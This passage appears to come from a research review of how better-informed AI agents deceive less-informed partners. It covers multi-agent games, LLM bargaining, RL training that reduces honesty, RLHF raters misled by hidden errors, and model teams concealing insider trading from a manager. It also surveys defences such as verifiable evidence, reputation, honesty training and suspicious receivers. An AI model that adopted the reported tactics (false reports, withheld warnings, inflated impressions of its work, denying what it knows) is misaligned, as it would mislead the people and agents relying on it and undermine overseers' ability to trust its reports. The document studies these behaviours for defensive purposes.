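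In one of the published runs, the reports and choices were:

| Round | True values | Reported values | Partner's cell was worth | Informed drone's cell was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 0, 2 | 2, −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0, −1 | 2, −1, 0, −1 | 1 | 2 |

Each time, the informed drone overstated the value of the second-best cell and understated that of the best one. The partner chose the overstated cell, which left the best one for the informed drone. Over the four rounds, the informed drone scored 8 and its partner 4. If the informed drone had reported truthfully and the partner had always chosen the most valuable cell, the scores would have been reversed.

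The team's total would have been 12 in both cases, so the false reports served the second objective without harming the first. An instruction to put the team first does not rule out deception that only changes how the team's score is divided.

Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values (56%) were false. The informed drone misreported in every run, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. Its most common false reports changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. By Sobel's definition, the false reports are lies if the drone knew the true values, because the numbers had an accepted meaning from the start.

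The test had no comparison condition in which the partner could see the map or the informed drone had nothing to gain, so it is hard to tell how many false reports were copying errors or how much the partner's ignorance mattered. The pattern of swapping the top two values suggests that many of the false reports were strategic. If so, the drone would have been responding to a described incentive, since it received no training on this task's rewards.

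### Knowing more without earning more

Better-informed agents do not always get better results, even when they mislead their partners. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargain over household goods such as a bag of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both submit a price and a written message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

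If the seller's limit is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.50, any price in between benefits both, and the $1 difference is the surplus they have to divide. In the unequal conditions, the informed side knew both limits, while the other side knew its own limit and the range from which the program had drawn its opponent's limit.

A separate language model rated each informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true statements. Across five models, the informed agents' average score was between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, slightly more trusting than the neutral value of 2.

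Yet the uninformed side got the better price with all five models, whether it was buying or selling, and captured 58% to 70% of the surplus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer in the example would have paid about $1.80, compared with about $2.00 when both sides knew both limits.

The uninformed side gained by opening with extreme offers. In about two thirds of trials, its first offer was beyond its opponent's true limit, compared with 5–7% of trials when both sides knew both limits. The informed side knew that a deal was possible and tended to settle. Standard bargaining theory predicts instead that the informed side should take most of the surplus.

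Messages had only a limited role in this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them from GPT-5.2's negotiations, an uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, while an uninformed seller kept nearly all of it. The same model played both sides in all of these tests, so a tougher opponent might have used its information better.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller bargaining test and got the opposite result. A supplier that knew the purchaser's maximum price captured up to 56% of the surplus in one version and 68% in another. But the supplier also knew that the purchaser needed the product urgently and had no other source, so the purchaser was in a weak position as well as unaware of what the supplier knew. Each condition had only three runs, and giving the supplier a little more information sometimes lowered its share.

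Elsewhere, lying has brought small gains or none. In the negotiations in *PieArena* (2026), the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference in lying (0.575 lies per message). This is a correlation, so some other difference between the two sides could explain it.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to eliminate the other players without revealing their role. All the players were Llama 3.2 agents with no extra training for the game. The impostors mostly gave vague answers and seldom made outright false statements. They became more deceptive under pressure from the other players, but this rarely helped them win.

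### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested how training an agent to maximise its payoff affects its honesty. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and did not include a term for honesty. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

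They first trained one side at a time, keeping its opponent fixed. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 0.45 of the surplus, or 45 cents in the example above. Training the seller raised it by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Prices shifted in the same directions and honesty also fell when the goods were more expensive ones that the model had not trained on.

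The trained agents also became tougher bargainers. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 0.3 of the surplus even when each side knew the other's limit, so exploiting an uninformed seller can't explain the whole gain.

Messages mattered more after training than before. Without them, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still got a high price when it made a deal, but it did so in only 2.5% of negotiations, compared with 63% when it could send messages.

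With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money on average. The seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, but that was enough for the buyer to recognize a losing deal and refuse it. Unequal information therefore doesn't explain the loss.

The honesty scores may sometimes have been lowered by hard bargaining rather than deception, because the judge saw the whole exchange, including the price offers. In one published example, the trained model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only its price offers had become more extreme. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different absolute scores. *The Point of No Return* (2026) avoids this problem in five settings, including car sales, by specifying all the hidden facts so that a program can label each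 deceptive action. But it uses equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, so it cannot show how often training produces deception.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. This training favoured the seller, led to fewer deals and reduced the two sides' combined gain by up to 0.14 of the surplus. When each side knew only its own limit, the trained buyers also became slightly more trusting (by about 0.15 on the credulity scale), even though they were learning from their own profit, which should have made them more suspicious.

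This is a small effect on a judged scale, but it is relevant to the public goods result, where the listening bias probably helped keep the uncertain agent responding to messages that cost it coins. The bargaining reward included no listening bonus, yet the buyers still did not become more sceptical. Pretraining may have made them trusting enough at the start that they did not need one.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that reward can make a language model less honest about private information. It tested one small model that had already learned from human writing how people bargain, so the training may have strengthened existing habits.

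### Evaluators who see less than the model

The less certain partner can also be a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The model often has information the raters lack, such as the full record of what it did on a computer. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

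Suppose an assistant runs a task that succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, and a failure is worth 0 if the user sees the error message. If the assistant hides the error, the failure is worth −2, because the user then relies on a broken result. The assistant can also print a detailed log that proves a success, but this wastes some of the user's time, so a success with the log is worth only 8.

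The rater sees only the screen. A visible error gets a rating of 0 and a detailed log gets 8. A blank screen is ambiguous. The rater thinks it means success two times out of three and a hidden failure otherwise, so it gets (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 2) = 6. The assistant's four possible habits then have these averages:

| Habit | True value to the user | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, prints no log | 5 | 3 |
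| Hides errors, prints no log | 4 | 6 |
| Shows errors, logs successes | 4 | 4 |
| Hides errors, logs successes | 3 | 7 |

Because the habit that is worst for the user gets the highest rating and the best one gets the lowest, training on these ratings would favour an assistant that hides its failures and wastes time proving its successes.

Lang and colleagues distinguish deceptive inflation, in which the model makes its work look better than it is, from overjustification, in which it gives up some real value to make a good impression. They prove that if the top-rated behaviour is not the best by the rater's own standards, it must show at least one of these faults compared with the behaviour that is best.

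The assistant's only reward in this example is the rater's approval, and the rater wants the task done well. Unlike the informed agent in the public goods game, the assistant has no separate interest in the outcome. The conflict arises entirely because the rater could not see everything that happened.

The example also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed during training, much like a receiver that has stopped learning. If the assistant logs every success and hides every error, a blank screen appears only after a failure. A rater who knew this would give a blank screen −2 instead of 6. Showing the error would then earn the assistant a higher rating than hiding it.

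## What protects the less certain agent

The rater in Lang and colleagues' example would do better if they could see the full record, if the assistant gained nothing by hiding errors, or if they were more suspicious of blank screens. The uncertain agent in the public goods game can likewise benefit from better information about f, a change in its partner's incentives, or a different way of responding to messages.

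### Closing the information gap

Better readings help the less certain agent whatever the sender does. If the agent with σ = 2 averages four independent readings, σ falls to 1 and its gain over never contributing rises from 0.46 coins a round to 0.75. With sixteen readings it would match the agent with σ = 0.5, which needed little advice. The readings have to be new measurements, because the mixture model's reinterpretation of old ones backfired with three players.

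When the receiver can check the sender's evidence, the sender can't lie but can still stay silent. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that silence may not help the sender either. Suppose the sender can either show the receiver a certified value of f or send nothing. The receiver has no reading of its own and contributes only if it expects to gain.

1. If the informed agent never shows anything, the partner expects a return of zero and keeps its coins. The informed agent therefore gains by showing the value when f is 3.5.
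2. Silence now means that f is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, and contributing would lose a coin on average. The informed agent therefore gains by showing 2.5 as well.
3. Silence now means that f is below 2, and the partner keeps its coins.

Economists call this unravelling. The partner ends up choosing correctly in every game, although the informed agent still cares only about its own coins.

The argument fails if the uncertain agent contributes by default, because the informed agent then has no reason to show evidence. The trained uncertain agent contributed in at least 95% of rounds, so it would first have to learn to keep its coins when it saw no evidence.

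Evidence can also be true but vague. If the informed agent can prove that f is at least 1.5 without proving its exact value, the proof works like the pooling sender's symbol 3 and still leads the partner to contribute when f is 1.5. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) analyses which outcomes a sender can reach with evidence alone. A partner could protect itself by assuming the lowest value consistent with the proof, so the informed agent would have to prove 2.5 or 3.5 exactly.

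People often fail to treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on disclosure therefore recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence.

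This suspicion lowers the partner's payoff when an honest sender can't produce its evidence. Suppose the certificate fails in 20% of the cooperative games. The partner's best choice is still to keep its coins when the sender is silent, but it now earns 0.20 coins a round less than the full coin it would earn with reliable evidence.

### Asking a second sender

A second informed sender can sometimes make both senders honest. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the state has several dimensions, two or more senders can together generally reveal it completely, however much their interests conflict with the receiver's.

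*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the method with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military. The policymaker sets education spending from the right-wing analyst's report alone and military spending from the left-wing analyst's report alone. Healthcare gets the rest. Each report then affects only a choice on which its analyst is unbiased, so neither analyst has a reason to lie.

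This works if spending can take any value, including negative ones. With a real budget, the two reports can add up to more than the total, and the policymaker has to respond without knowing who lied. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty is still possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states. Full honesty is impossible if the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. The policymaker also has to know the biases to decide which report to use for what. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a receiver that is unsure of the biases.

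The public goods game has only one unknown number, so two senders can't divide it up in this way. All its players also gain from one another's contributions. The uncertain agent could decide to contribute only if two informed players both reported that f was above 2. If one of them were honest, the other would neither gain nor lose by lying, unless the honest one made a mistake, in which case it would gain. Senders that learn by trial and error would therefore both come to lie more often.

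A second sender that always wanted the uncertain agent to keep its coins would not solve the problem. The two senders would disagree in every game, and the uncertain agent could not tell which one was right.

### Reputation and a different reward

A reputation for lying reduces what the sender earns in later rounds. Suppose an uncertain agent with σ = 2 follows its partner's messages until it catches a lie, and relies on its own reading from then on. A lie at f = 1.5 earns the sender 3 coins immediately. Afterwards the sender gets about 2.46 coins a round from its partner's contributions, instead of 3.00. Honesty therefore earns more only if the sender expects at least six more rounds with partners that know its record. In the deception experiment, each agent learned from the payoff of a single round, so a future loss of trust could not have discouraged it from lying.

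In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan and colleagues tested reputation in the same game, with ten deep Q-network agents. In each of 10,000 epochs, two agents played 200 rounds at one value of f between 0.5 and 3.5. All ten were equally uncertain about f (σ = 2), and they had no message channel. The study therefore shows how reputation affects contributions under uncertainty, but not whether it prevents deception.

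Each agent had a good or bad reputation, which its current partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation was good, or by keeping its coins when its partner's was bad. Any other choice earned it a bad reputation. When f was below 1, reputations did not change, because contributing would have hurt both players.

Orzan and colleagues also tried an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the agent generates for itself:

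R = 0.1 × (actual payoff) + 0.9 × (payoff the agent would expect against a copy of itself)

Against a copy of itself, an agent gets a higher payoff by contributing whenever f is above 1. The agent calculates this imagined payoff from its noisy reading of f. The table gives average contribution rates over 20 runs.

| f | Exact readings | Noisy readings | Noisy, with reputation | Noisy, with intrinsic reward | Noisy, with both |
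|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

If two players contribute at an average rate p, they earn an average of 4 + 4(f − 1)p coins each. By this formula, reputation raises the average payoff over the four games by about 0.6 coins a round, the intrinsic reward by 1.0, and the two together by 1.1. Nearly all of the gain comes from the game with f = 3.5. At f = 0.5, reputation lowers the payoff by about 0.3 coins a round and the intrinsic reward lowers it by about 0.4.

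Both mechanisms made agents contribute more in every game. This helped agents that contributed too seldom, but the deceived agent contributed too often at low f. To protect it, a reputation would have to depend on whether the sender's messages were true, not on how often the sender contributed. Someone would then have to find out f after each round. The norm Orzan and colleagues used already requires this to some extent, since it differs for games with f below 1.

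### Charging for messages and training for honesty

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes cheap talk from signalling, in which messages are credible because they are costly. A fee would work in the four public goods games because the sender's gain from a contribution rises with f, from 1 coin to 3, 5 and then 7. If sending symbol 3 cost 4 coins, it would be worth sending only when f is 2.5 or 3.5, so it would be a completely reliable sign that f has one of those values.

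An honest sender would have to pay the fee in half of all rounds, leaving it only 1 of the 3 coins a round that it gets from its partner's contributions. It would do better with no channel, because a partner with σ = 2 that followed its own reading would give it 2.46 coins. A fine of more than 3 coins for each lie would also make the sender honest, and an honest sender would never pay it, but someone would have to check the messages against f. An informed player can also send a costly signal by contributing first, which worked better than words in the Tilburg experiments.

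Developers can try to train language models directly to be honest. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game with four agents and four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. If two agents share a food room, they score 1 each, and if three or more share it, they score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The agents talk for 35 seconds before they can start choosing rooms.

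With no instruction to deceive, the open model Qwen3.6-27B behaved deceptively in 86% of its 49 runs as the informed agent. Casey and colleagues count withholding the warning as deception, so this figure includes more than false statements. They then tried two interventions:

| Informed agent | Deceptive runs | Runs in which another agent entered the death room | Runs in which the informed agent had a food room to itself |
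|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Strongest honesty steering | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. The training taught the model to prefer honest answers even when its inputs had been altered to push it towards dishonest ones. Neither method used examples from this game. The less certain agents benefited, but the informed agent got a room to itself much less often, so an operator who wants the best result for its own agent has a reason to avoid both methods. Part of that loss may have occurred because opponents could act on the warning before the informed agent had claimed a room.

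Honesty training also carried over to a different task in *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated firm, teams of models traded on inside information and hid this from a manager. In the condition with the greatest pressure and with instructions to act ethically, the share of runs in which they kept up the deception under questioning fell from 80% to 3% after training on general examples of honesty.

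### Commitment to a reporting rule

A sender that commits to a reporting rule before it sees the state can't change its message when a lie would help it. Economists call this setup Bayesian persuasion. The commitment makes messages informative, but the sender may still take all of the benefit.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, a total of

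0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

A committed sender could do the same in the public goods game. With the scaled rewards the agents learned from, it could send symbol 3 whenever f was 1.5 or more and in two sevenths of the rounds with f = 0.5. After symbol 3, a partner with no reading of f would then earn exactly the same on average whether or not it contributed.

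Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea into training. Their sender maximises its own reward but pays a penalty if the receiver would do better by disobeying its messages. In the basic version, each message recommends an action a, and for every other action a′ the sender must satisfy

Σₛ P(s) · φ(a | s) · [w(s, a) − w(s, a′)] ≥ 0

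Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is how often the sender recommends a in that state, and w is the receiver's payoff. The condition means that when the sender recommends a, the receiver does at least as well on average with a as with a′.

In one test, a professor writes letters for students, one third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. With ordinary policy-gradient learning, the letters ended up carrying no information. With the constraint, the professor learned its best rule, which is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Two thirds of the students then get jobs, and the employer breaks even. The letters became honest under an older method called DIAL, in which the receiver's learning signal also trains the sender.

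Lin and colleagues found that a safety margin, which requires the receiver to gain by a set amount, also made the letters more honest. The margin would be essential in the public goods game because the general version of their constraint compares the receiver's responses to different symbols. If the uncertain agent contributed after every symbol, as it may have done in the experiment, those responses would be identical and the constraint would have no effect without a margin. The method also needs the receiver's policy, or an estimate of it, during training. A designer who trains both agents has access to that policy, but the constraint would not apply to an agent trained by someone else.

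Committing to a signaling rule also helps the sender less if the receiver doesn't know the rule. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver that has to infer the rule from repeated play. They prove an upper limit on the sender's resulting loss. This limit is lower when there are fewer signals and the receiver's best actions are more distinct. In a safety-alert example, their method accordingly produced rules with fewer signals. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extends the committed sender to language models that write and read letters in ordinary text.

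Commitment can even hurt a receiver that gets checkable evidence. Without commitment, unravelling can force the sender to reveal everything, whereas a committed sender can choose in advance to hide some information. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested this with people in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. As theory predicts, commitment led senders to reveal less when messages were checkable and more when they weren't, although some senders failed to take advantage of it.

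The receiver does better if it can also make commitments. An employer could refuse to hire anyone until the letters became fully honest, even though this would hurt the employer in the meantime. *Information Bargaining* (Lin and Zhu, 2025) models persuasion as this kind of negotiation. It distinguishes between the sender's advantage in knowing more and its advantage in proposing the reporting rule first. A designer could remove the second advantage by writing the rule on the receiver's behalf, even if the sender still knew more.

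### A more suspicious receiver

The uncertain agent can always ignore a sender that gains from misleading it, but doing so lowers its payoff if the sender is honest. The table shows what an agent with σ = 2 would earn per round in the four games, compared with never contributing. The dishonest sender uses symbol 3 in every game.

| Receiver's rule | Honest sender | Dishonest sender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
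| Obey symbol 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ignore messages | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weigh symbol 3 against its own reading | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The last rule assumes that the two kinds of sender are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the agent should contribute after symbol 3 if its reading is above about 0.84, instead of the usual threshold of 2, and keep its coins after symbol 7. Compared with full trust, this costs the agent 0.12 coins a round with an honest sender and saves it 0.40 with a dishonest one. The agent has to know roughly how common honest senders are, and people are not always good at such judgements. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers put too much weight on biased messages, and others in which they discounted information too much.

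An agent can improve on a fixed level of suspicion by comparing a sender's messages with its behaviour. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tried this in the coverage task of Blumenkamp and Prorok, where a self-interested robot had learned to send its teammates false maps. Each robot sends the others its observations. A receiver works out what it would have done with those observations and estimates how much worse the sender's actual move was. If the difference is above a threshold, the receiver trusts that sender less. For example, a robot would look suspicious if it reported that the cells on its left were already covered and then moved left.

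The defence needed no extra training and performed about as well as a filter trained to reject unusual messages. It kept working after the cooperative robots had retrained and changed their messages, whereas the filter became ineffective. Its main fault was distrusting cooperative robots more often than it trusted the self-interested one, though there were three cooperative robots to misjudge and only one self-interested one. It also assumes that teammates share a policy or can inspect one another's, and that an outside authority verifies each robot's location.

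A simpler version might work in the public goods game, because the informed agent also chooses whether to contribute. If it sent symbol 3 in every game and contributed at the published rates, it would keep its own coins after about 49% of its encouraging messages, compared with about 10% for an honest sender that made the same mistakes. Over 20 encouraging messages, the uncertain agent would see the misleading sender keep its coins about ten times and the honest one about twice.

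If the informed agent could keep its partner's trust only by contributing whenever it encouraged a contribution, its incentives would change too. At f = 0.5 it would have to give up 3 coins to gain 1, so it would stop encouraging its partner. At f = 1.5 it would give up 1 coin to gain 3, so both would contribute and earn 6 coins each instead of 4. The uncertain agent could still have a false belief about f, but would no longer lose coins because of it. This works only if the sender values later rounds enough, and it can't work for a sender such as the professor, who takes no action that the receiver could compare with the letters.

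Casey and colleagues measured the harm distrust can do when the sender is honest. In their main experiment, each game included four of eight frontier models. Among the less certain agents that heard from an honest informed agent, 44% of those that voiced doubt entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. This is a correlation, but the gap was large even within single models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, where the rates were 75% and 10%. The doubt was understandable, since nobody had told these agents that one agent in the game was informed, and a greedy agent might call a room deadly to keep it for itself.

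In another version, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without identifying that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Honest warnings also became far more effective. An agent entered the death room in only one of 229 honest runs, compared with 88% before. Based on the transcripts, Casey and colleagues suspect that the others pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it had to either share what it knew or deny knowing it. Runs with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42 out of 392, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied having the information.
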